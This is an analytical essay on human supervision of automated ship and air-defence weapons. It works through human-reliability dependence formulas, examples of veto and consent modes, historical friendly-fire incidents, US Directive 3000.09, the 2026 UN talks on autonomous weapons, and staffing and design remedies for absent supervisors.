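All five are versions of one expression, as Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out:

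miss rate = a + (1 − a) × N

Here *a* is the degree of dependence, which is 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. The effect is the same as if the supervisor always missed a fraction *a* of the automation's errors and checked the rest normally.

The miss rate therefore cannot fall below a, however good the supervisor is. With high dependence, training that cuts the basic miss rate from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the actual rate only from 0.55 to 0.505. Giving the same supervisor enough separate information to reduce dependence from high to low would cut the actual rate to 0.145 without extra training.

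Swain and Guttmann wrote the formulas for one human action following another, not for a person checking a computer. The arithmetic also applies to air defence, but their advice on choosing a level of dependence may not.

### How independent is a second look?

That advice is cautious. A 1980 draft of the handbook, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission released for comment, described complete independence between human actions as unusual. It expected dependence to increase when tasks were close together in time, space or function, and when the people doing them had similar training, status and responsibilities. It advised analysts who were unsure between two levels of dependence to choose the higher. By these criteria, two officers at neighbouring consoles who look at the same track within seconds of each other are far from independent.

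The draft illustrates the levels of dependence with someone checking the sums on a tax return. Adding a column of figures again in the same direction gives high dependence, while adding it in the opposite direction gives low dependence. The dependence is still not zero, because a badly written 3 that looks like an 8 can cause the same mistake both times. A supervisor's rereading of the computer's label resembles the first check and working out an aircraft's height trend is closer to the second, but neither helps if the radar data is wrong.

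Checks that organisations intend to be independent often are not. Human Reliability's *checking is important for everyday life but can be critical* (2024) summarises a study by Westbrook and colleagues of nurses who had to double-check medicines. Nurses complied with the rule more than 90 per cent of the time, but only 1 per cent of the checks were independent. The researchers found no significant link between mandatory double checks and medication errors.

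A worked example in Bell and Swain (1983), *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, resembles the case of a distracted supervisor. Two control-room operators respond to a small leak of reactor coolant, one working at the panels and the other directing a colleague by telephone. Bell and Swain assume high dependence between the two and judge that the operator on the telephone will catch about half of the other's errors. They estimate that the operator at the panels will forget one monitoring task 2 per cent of the time, so the chance that the task is forgotten and nobody corrects the omission is 0.02 × 0.51, or about 1 per cent. If the two operators were treated as independent and equally reliable, the estimate would be 0.04 per cent, about 25 times lower.

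### Adding absence

A supervisor may also be unavailable. Suppose this is the case 20 per cent of the time, and that the supervisor's failures are independent of the automation's for the rest. In veto mode, every false label leads to a shot while the supervisor is away, so the overall miss rate is:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

The system then fires at 2.8 friendly tracks in 1,000, nearly three times as many as with a supervisor who is always available. This calculation has the same form as the handbook formulas. In veto mode, high dependence leads the system to fire at as many friendly tracks as it would with a supervisor who is away half the time.

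The miss rate of 0.28 applies if false labels are spread evenly over time. But they may cluster when the supervisor is least able to help, such as when many aircraft return at once during an attack. If half of all false labels came during the 20 per cent of the time when the supervisor was unavailable, the miss rate would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55.

To compare this with consent mode, in which the system cannot fire while the supervisor is absent, suppose the automation recognises every real threat and a supervisor who is present wrongly stops 1 in 20 shots at those threats.

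| | Always available, either mode | Unavailable 20% of the time, veto mode | Unavailable 20% of the time, consent mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly tracks fired at, per 1,000 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Real threats not fired at, per 100 | 5 | 4 | 24 |

In each mode, the supervisor's absence slightly improves one of the two results, because an absent supervisor cannot make mistakes. A navy that counted only friendly-fire incidents could therefore conclude that leaving the post unstaffed in consent mode improves safety.

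Which mode produces fewer errors depends on the ratio of threats to friendly tracks. Compared with consent mode, veto mode fires at two more friends for every 1,000 friendly tracks and two more threats for every ten real threats. The two modes therefore make equally many errors when there are ten threats per 1,000 friendly tracks. But a commander who considered an unopposed missile ten times worse than a shot at a friendly aircraft would prefer veto mode whenever there was more than one threat per 1,000 friendly tracks.

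### Why most hostile labels can be wrong

If the automation labels 1 in 100 friendly aircraft as hostile, the share of its hostile labels that are correct depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying. With 1,000 friendly tracks and one missile, it produces about ten false hostile labels and one correct one, so only about 1 hostile label in 11 is correct.

The table shows the share of shots that would be aimed at real threats, assuming the same invented error rates and a supervisor who is always available.

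| Friendly tracks for each threat | No supervisor | Independent check | Check with high dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 95% |
| 100 | 50% | 90% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 49% | 15% |
| 4,600 | 2% | 17% | 4% |

The ratio of 4,600 to 1 comes from the 2003 war in Iraq, but the error rates do not. Patriot units shot down far fewer friendly aircraft than these rates would imply.

An independent check is very valuable in heavy friendly traffic, but with 1,000 friendly tracks for each threat, about half the shots are still mistakes. The automation's own error rate has to be much lower. If it marked 1 friendly track in 10,000 as hostile, about 91 per cent of its hostile labels would be right in the same traffic, before any check.

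The proportion of tracks that are hostile also affects how much a supervisor should trust a hostile label. A supervisor who rejected every hostile label during a quiet patrol would usually be right, and would learn a habit that could be fatal in an attack. During a raid with ten friendly tracks for each missile, 91 per cent of the same system's hostile labels would be correct.

### What early warning adds

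Early warning gives people time to return to their posts, change a weapon's mode or ask another unit about a track. In the consent-mode example, suppose that warnings cut the supervisor's unavailability during attacks from 20 to 10 per cent. The share of threats that nobody fires at would fall from 24 to 14.5 per cent, even if the warnings gave no new information about what the object was. This benefit depends on people using the time well, which USS Stark's crew did not do despite having more than an hour.

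A warning can also be evidence about the object's identity. With 1,000 friendly tracks for each threat, the odds that a hostile label is right are 1 to 10. If an aircraft's crew then reports a missile from the aircraft's own sensors, and such a report is 50 times as likely for a missile as for a friendly aircraft mislabelled by the ship's system, the odds become 5 to 1. The chance of a real missile rises from 9 to 83 per cent.

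If the aircraft's crew had only repeated the ship's label from the data link, the chance that the contact was a missile would still be 9 per cent. They would give the same report whether it was a missile or a mislabelled friend, so the report adds no information. An officer who mistook it for a separate observation would put the chance at 83 per cent instead of 9.

In a similar example from the handbook's draft, a firm that prepares tax returns cannot detect a believable but false record of expenses if it has only the customer's figures. The commander who approved USS Vincennes's shot in 1988 was in the same position, while the crew of USS Sides had their own readings. A supervisor can often tell a repeated label from a separate observation by asking what the other crew detected and with which sensor.

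A general warning that an attack is likely rightly makes the crew more suspicious of every unidentified track, but it does not help them tell which track is the missile. If friendly aircraft are returning at the same time, the warning makes the crew more likely to fire at them too.

### How good are the numbers?

The weakest part of the handbook model is its values for a. Yang and Park write that Swain and Guttmann assigned them without a documented basis and recommended revising them as data became available. Analysts have nevertheless used them unchanged for more than four decades.

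Yang and Park made a first attempt to measure dependence by having students start up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, with 12 to 16 trials each, their estimates of a ran from about 20 to 100 per cent. All eight estimates are above the handbook's value for moderate dependence, but they are very rough. One of the two estimates of 100 per cent rests on a single student who failed both actions, and the other on two students. Every pair listed had at least one such double failure. A pair without one would have produced an estimate of zero, so the list may exaggerate how strong dependence usually is.

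The 1980 draft acknowledges other limits. It describes its models as hypotheses and bases many error rates on its authors' judgement, and they had not studied computer systems or video displays, which are central to air defence. Bell and Swain add that there was relatively little information on errors of interpretation and decision-making. These errors matter most when an officer has to decide whether a track is a missile.

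The formulas also cover only positive dependence, in which one failure makes another more likely. Sometimes one failure makes another less likely. A computer might mislabel an airliner because of an odd radar return, while a person who knew the timetable would recognise it easily. A run of errors can also expose a fault that a single error would not. In one of the draft's examples, a technician whose test equipment is set wrongly adjusts the first instrument without suspicion, but has a 90 per cent chance of realising the mistake when the second also seems to need adjusting. Swain and Guttmann estimated the technician's chances directly because their formulas did not fit the case. An air-defence crew might begin to doubt its IFF equipment in the same way after several friendly aircraft in a row failed to answer.

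Later methods pay more attention to the situation people are in. *Human Reliability Assessment method applied to investigate human factors in NDT* (2023), a French nuclear-industry study, criticises early methods for neglecting context. In 2021 the NRC published a newer dependence model that accounts for how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions. This model suits air defence better, because a false hostile label changes what the supervisor expects to see. But it does not supply the missing numbers, and *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) lists the joint analysis of AI failure and human error among the gaps in research on industrial plants.

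No public source gives a measured value of *a* for an air-defence crew. The invented miss rate of 1 in 10 is close to the rate at which wrong advice misled West Point cadets, but the mistakes of the computer advising them did not come from a fault that also affected what the cadets saw.

Measuring dependence would take many trials, because the crew's miss rate can be measured only on tracks that the automation mislabels. If the automation mislabelled 1 in 100 friendly tracks, a crew would see about ten false labels in 1,000 friendly tracks. If the crew missed five of them, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its miss rate would run from about 19 to 81 per cent, which includes the handbook's results for both moderate and high dependence. With 50 misses in 100 false labels, the interval would narrow to between 40 and 60 per cent.

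## What a system should do when nobody answers: rules, staffing and design

Before an attack, a designer or commander has to decide what an automated weapon will do if its supervisor does not respond. The weapon can fire, hold fire, or fire only within narrow limits of place, time, speed and target type. Firing by default endangers more friendly forces, while holding fire lets more threats through. The limits are meant to let the weapon fire unsupervised only where a mistake is least likely.

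### How a narrow limit works

Suppose a ship's weapon may fire without approval only at objects flying below 50 metres and approaching at more than 250 metres a second. The table applies this hypothetical rule to four objects from earlier cases and to a typical slow drone.

| Object | Height and speed | Result with nobody at the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Exocets fired at USS Stark, 1987 | A few metres, about 300 m/s | Fire |
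| Silkworm fired at USS Missouri, 1991 | 114 m, 311 m/s | Hold, because it is too high |
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | About 4,100 m, 195 m/s | Hold |
| F/A-18 about to land, 2024 | Low, perhaps 72 m/s | Hold, if it has already slowed down |
| Propeller-driven attack drone | Low, often around 50 m/s | Hold, because it is too slow |

The rule spares the airliner and probably the fighter, but it also lets through the Silkworm and the drone. Raising the height limit to 150 metres would catch the Silkworm but put at risk any friendly jet flying fast and low. Lowering the speed limit enough to catch the drone would put at risk helicopters and aircraft coming in to land. Speed and height limits therefore work best against a threat that moves differently from any friendly aircraft, such as a sea-skimming missile. These limits do not protect whatever is behind the target, which is how USS Iwo Jima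 and USS Missouri were hit.

Everything outside the limits still needs a person, so a bounded weapon reduces the harm from an absent supervisor but does not remove it.

### When conditions change after the rules are set

With preset rules, people make their judgements before the attack. The officers who write Aegis doctrine have time to argue about the wording and test it, which nobody can do in the last 30 seconds of an attack. But their judgement depends on assumptions that may be false by the time the weapon fires.

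Laurent Gisel, head of the weapons unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told the news agency AFP that a soldier may surrender or be wounded after someone activates a weapon but before it fires, and that the weapon may not take this change into account (Head Topics, *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*). In air defence, the change is more likely to be a failed transponder on a jet, strike aircraft returning early or a friendly ship moving into the line of fire.

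One option is to make each rule expire after a few hours, so that somebody has to review it. Another is to suspend a rule when something it depends on fails. For example, a rule that relies on identification friend or foe (IFF) could stop applying as soon as the equipment began losing replies. With either option, a rule could lapse while the operations room was empty or busy. The ship would then switch from veto mode to consent mode, and a crew that still believed the weapon would fire by itself would have no reason to act. The weapon would therefore have to signal the change to someone who could respond.

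### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on these choices is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, lists editions from November 2012, May 2017 and January 2023.

The older edition of the Department of Defense's text allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to select and engage targets, other than people, to intercept "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on staffed installations or crewed platforms. A saturation attack uses more weapons than the defence can deal with one by one. The 2023 edition keeps and widens this permission. According to DefenseScoop (2023), it exempts such weapons from the senior-level review that other autonomous weapons need, if an operator supervises them and they engage objects, not people. It also covers defence over a network and the protection of deployed drones and robotic vehicles.

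Restricting targets to objects does little to protect the crew of a misidentified aircraft, because an aircraft is still an object when people are inside it.

The directive is commonly said to define a supervised weapon as one whose operators can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. This definition describes what the equipment must make possible, so a ship could meet it with nobody at the console. On a natural reading, though, a weapon that nobody is watching is no longer supervised and loses the exemption. The directive also requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't specify what level is appropriate.

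Two other provisions come closer to covering an operator who does not answer. By common accounts, a weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask an operator before continuing. If the operator does not answer, the weapon should stop. Under the older text, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that loses communications must not engage any target that an authorised person has not already selected. By common accounts, the 2023 edition keeps this rule. It would prevent an armed drone boat from firing on new targets after its radio link failed, but it does not apply to a crewed ship, such as a destroyer, whose officer is absent.

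Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive lists human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, degraded communications and unanticipated situations among possible failures. The directive therefore allows for the possibility that a supervisor will sometimes be unable to help.

Officials have often misread the policy as requiring human approval for every shot. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, quotes a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who said in 2021 that a human had to authorise the engagement at some point in the decision cycle. CSIS says he was wrong. War on the Rocks, a defence website, likewise argues that the policy does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

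As of late 2026, the directive's 2023 text is probably still in force, though its status is unsettled. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, says a presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That period ended in early September, but there is no clear public sign of a new edition. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported committee approval, which does not make the rules law.

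### How officials described the supervisor in 2026

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a new chapter that foresees a move from people starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter says future warfare may be fast enough to require completely autonomous systems, and it warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. It covers targeting in general and sets no rule for air defence.

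A Phalanx gun in automatic mode selects and fires at targets by itself. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is consistent with how the Phalanx works only if the official was excluding older, rule-based automation, or if the critical decision is switching the gun to automatic. A British minister's 2014 description of the same gun was ambiguous in the same way.

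Counter-drone policy in 2026 focused on delays that come well before any shot. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memo signed on 28 September, in which Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. He also wrote that delivering a system counts as a success only if trained people with the right permissions can use it. The memo covers approvals to buy, connect and field equipment, and the department said that it leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon reissued the memo in November.

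### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 their expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement. The elements describe such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by the person operating it. The legal scholar Aurel Sari examines this description in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

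It is unclear whether this covers a Phalanx in automatic mode, which kills nobody if it hits only missiles but can also hit a crewed aircraft. Sari worries that the words "operating together" could bring in sensors and computers that only feed data to a weapon, and that these might then need legal review. That could be useful for air defence, because faults in data links and identification equipment contributed to the losses of the Tornado in 2003 and the F/A-18 in 2024, and a review of the launcher alone would have missed them.

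An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), proposed limits on the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements, much the same limits that define a bounded default. The adopted report requires human judgement and control and includes measures for exercising them, according to the expert group's chair in an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to predictability and reliability after Russia and the United States insisted on changes. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria's delegate also complained that important paragraphs were deleted at the last minute.

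The agreement on human control leaves much undecided. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should decide the forms of control for itself. Turkey said, in another United Nations transcript, that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Under either view, a government could leave a Phalanx in automatic mode with nobody at the console and still claim to have human control.

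The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference did not agree to negotiate one immediately, which 163 states had urged in a General Assembly committee the month before.

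Ship defences are not the main target of this campaign. Gisel said that crews oversee them without approving each strike, and he considered the risk relatively limited when they are used on the high seas against missiles with identifiable signatures. That is fair for civilians on the open ocean, but less so for narrow waters such as the Gulf, or for friendly ships and aircraft nearby.

### Is the supervision nominal?

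Bode and Watts argue that human control over air defence has become largely meaningless at the moment of firing. Meaningful control is commonly said to require time to deliberate and an understanding of both the system and the situation, and operators of modern air defence systems often lack all three. Bode and Watts also worry that, because dozens of militaries already accept such limited supervision, governments may come to treat it as the standard for other autonomous weapons.

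Human supervision can be real even at high speed if the supervisor has some separate information. In about a minute, Michael Riley on HMS Gloucester drew on knowledge that his radar did not provide. Real supervision can still go wrong, as it did when the crew of USS Vincennes trusted one another over the machine. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the last few seconds of a missile's flight support the view that supervision at high speed is not real.

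Drills could measure whether a crew's supervision is only nominal. If a crew rejects 30 of 100 false hostile labels and also 30 of 100 correct ones, it is not telling them apart, and its refusals save some friends only by letting threats through at the same rate. A crew that rejects 80 of the false labels and 5 of the correct ones is catching most of the system's errors while letting few threats through. Commanders who claim meaningful control should be able to produce such figures, but none are public.

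### Can expert crews make automation acceptable?

Scharre accepts automation in air defence under the conditions he found on Aegis ships: tested doctrine, a firing key and trained people at the consoles. On this view, an automatic shot carries out a decision that people made in advance, with more time and care than a hurried approval would get. By common accounts, Scharre compares the Aegis community with other organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carrier flight-deck crews, and contrasts it with the Patriot units of 2003.

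Scharre's argument depends on both the automation and the crews, and Aegis ships shot down Flight 655 and the F/A-18. People made both decisions to fire, so neither case shows automatic fire going wrong, but both cast doubt on the crews. USS Gettysburg's strike group had passed its certification before the deployment, so outsiders cannot assume that a certified crew is an expert one. Hawley also thinks it is unclear what adequate training would be.

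Scharre's strongest evidence also comes from the most favourable circumstances. He watched a prepared crew in a simulator, under an experienced captain. Few other militaries are likely to have the US Navy's money or training time. Scharre reportedly doubts that even the best organisations can eliminate accidents, which is one of his reasons for keeping people able to intervene. His conditions are a sensible minimum for using automatic modes, but a government would have to show that its crews meet them.

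### The cost of waiting

People can die if a system waits for human approval when many missiles arrive together. In the earlier example of a ship with a 20-metre mast, suppose one officer must approve each shot and takes 8 seconds per decision. Missiles flying at 300 metres a second take 89 seconds to reach the ship from the horizon. If the last useful launch is 60 seconds after the missiles cross the horizon, the officer can approve seven shots. In a raid of 12, five missiles go unopposed, even though the officer was present and made no mistakes. At 900 metres a second, with the last useful launch at 20 seconds, the officer can approve only two shots.

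The radar might also depend on a distant supervisor whom an enemy can cut off. War on the Rocks makes a similar argument, that autonomous weapons matter more as the United States prepares to fight in the Pacific without reliable communications.

Much of this is an argument against approving each missile engagement separately. An officer can approve the response to a whole raid in one decision, as Captain Galluch planned to do with his package of doctrine statements. That removes the queue of approvals, but it makes the officer responsible for everything the package might match, including a friendly jet returning during the attack. Early warning also helps, since a crew told of a raid ten minutes ahead can choose the system's mode before the first missile appears.

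The case for automatic fire in a mass attack rests mostly on arithmetic rather than the combat record. People died on HMS Sheffield and USS Stark because nobody acted against one or two missiles, although there were minutes to spare. Those cases show the danger of holding fire by default, but neither crew was overwhelmed by numbers. The 2003 war did not test the Air Force's restriction on Patriot fire either. The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to raids and has little bearing on quiet patrols, when most mistaken shots at friendly forces would probably happen.

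### Staffing and design remedies

No navy appears to have published a controlled trial of these remedies with its own air-defence crews. The table lists the closest evidence, nearly all of it from cases and experiments described earlier.

| Measure | Nearest test or experience | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum staffing | In a flight simulator, a second crew member did not reduce errors | Whether a second person helps when the first is away |
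| Alarms that escalate | No well-known test with air-defence crews | How many false alarms a crew would tolerate |
| Remote backup supervisor | The US Navy runs its crewless test ship from shore | Whether the link would survive jamming |
| Return to a safe mode | Patriot launchers in standby, 2003 | Whether a clearer design would have prevented the shot |
| Fault displays | Pilots who saw an aid's changing confidence had fewer stalls in a simulator | Whether a display of IFF faults would work as well |
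| Wider authority to cease fire | An abort in the Aegis simulator | How often people would stop a correct shot |

**Minimum staffing.** A rule that names the tasks someone must always be able to do, such as changing the weapon's mode and authorising fire, and forbids anyone to leave before a relief takes over, would be better than one that only sets a minimum number of people. A minimum number would not have helped Sheffield or Stark, where the operations rooms had people in them. If two qualified people are each away 10 per cent of the time, independently of each other, both are away 1 per cent of the time. A handover rule could bring that close to zero without adding anyone. The experiment with a second crew member tested whether two people catch more errors, not whether one covers for the other, so it is not evidence against this.

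On USS Chancellorsville, an alarm could have gone directly to all three officers who were allowed to authorise use of the gun, instead of depending on one operator's call. Such an alarm should reach them all at once, because trying each officer in turn for 10 seconds would take 30 seconds, a third of the slower missile's flight and all of the faster one's. An early track should trigger the alarm, since the Phalanx's own alert comes too late to pass on. The drawback is false alarms, which led an operator on USS Stark to switch off the sound.

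A backup supervisor on another ship could take over when nobody answers, but would do little to catch a false track if both people see the same one, as when the commander in Bahrain approved the shot at Flight 655. The link to the backup may also fail, as Link 16 did on the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, so the weapon would still need a default for when the backup does not answer either.

A weapon could return to a safe mode when its supervisor leaves, but only if it can detect that they have left. It might require a button press every few minutes, as devices in train cabs do, but people can learn to press a button without paying attention. It is also unclear which mode is safe, because standby protects a passing airliner but endangers a ship under attack. A commander could choose consent mode as the fallback on a routine patrol and a narrow automatic rule when missiles are expected.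 Readying a weapon and letting it fire should also require separate actions, which was not the case for the Patriot launchers in 2003, according to Hawley.

Fault displays have the best experimental support, although the experiments involved pilots, not air-defence crews. The display has to show the equipment's current condition.

**Authority to cease fire.** It is reasonable to require a senior officer to start an engagement, but others could be allowed to stop one. The lawyer who noticed Gettysburg's error had no quick way to stop the second shot. Wider authority would lead to some mistaken halts. During a five-second halt, a missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres. That delay is tolerable for a long-range interceptor but uses up most of the time a Phalanx has to fire. Restricting each halt to a single track, and to the longer-range missiles, would limit the damage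 from a mistaken halt while still giving a crew the chance to destroy its own missile in flight.
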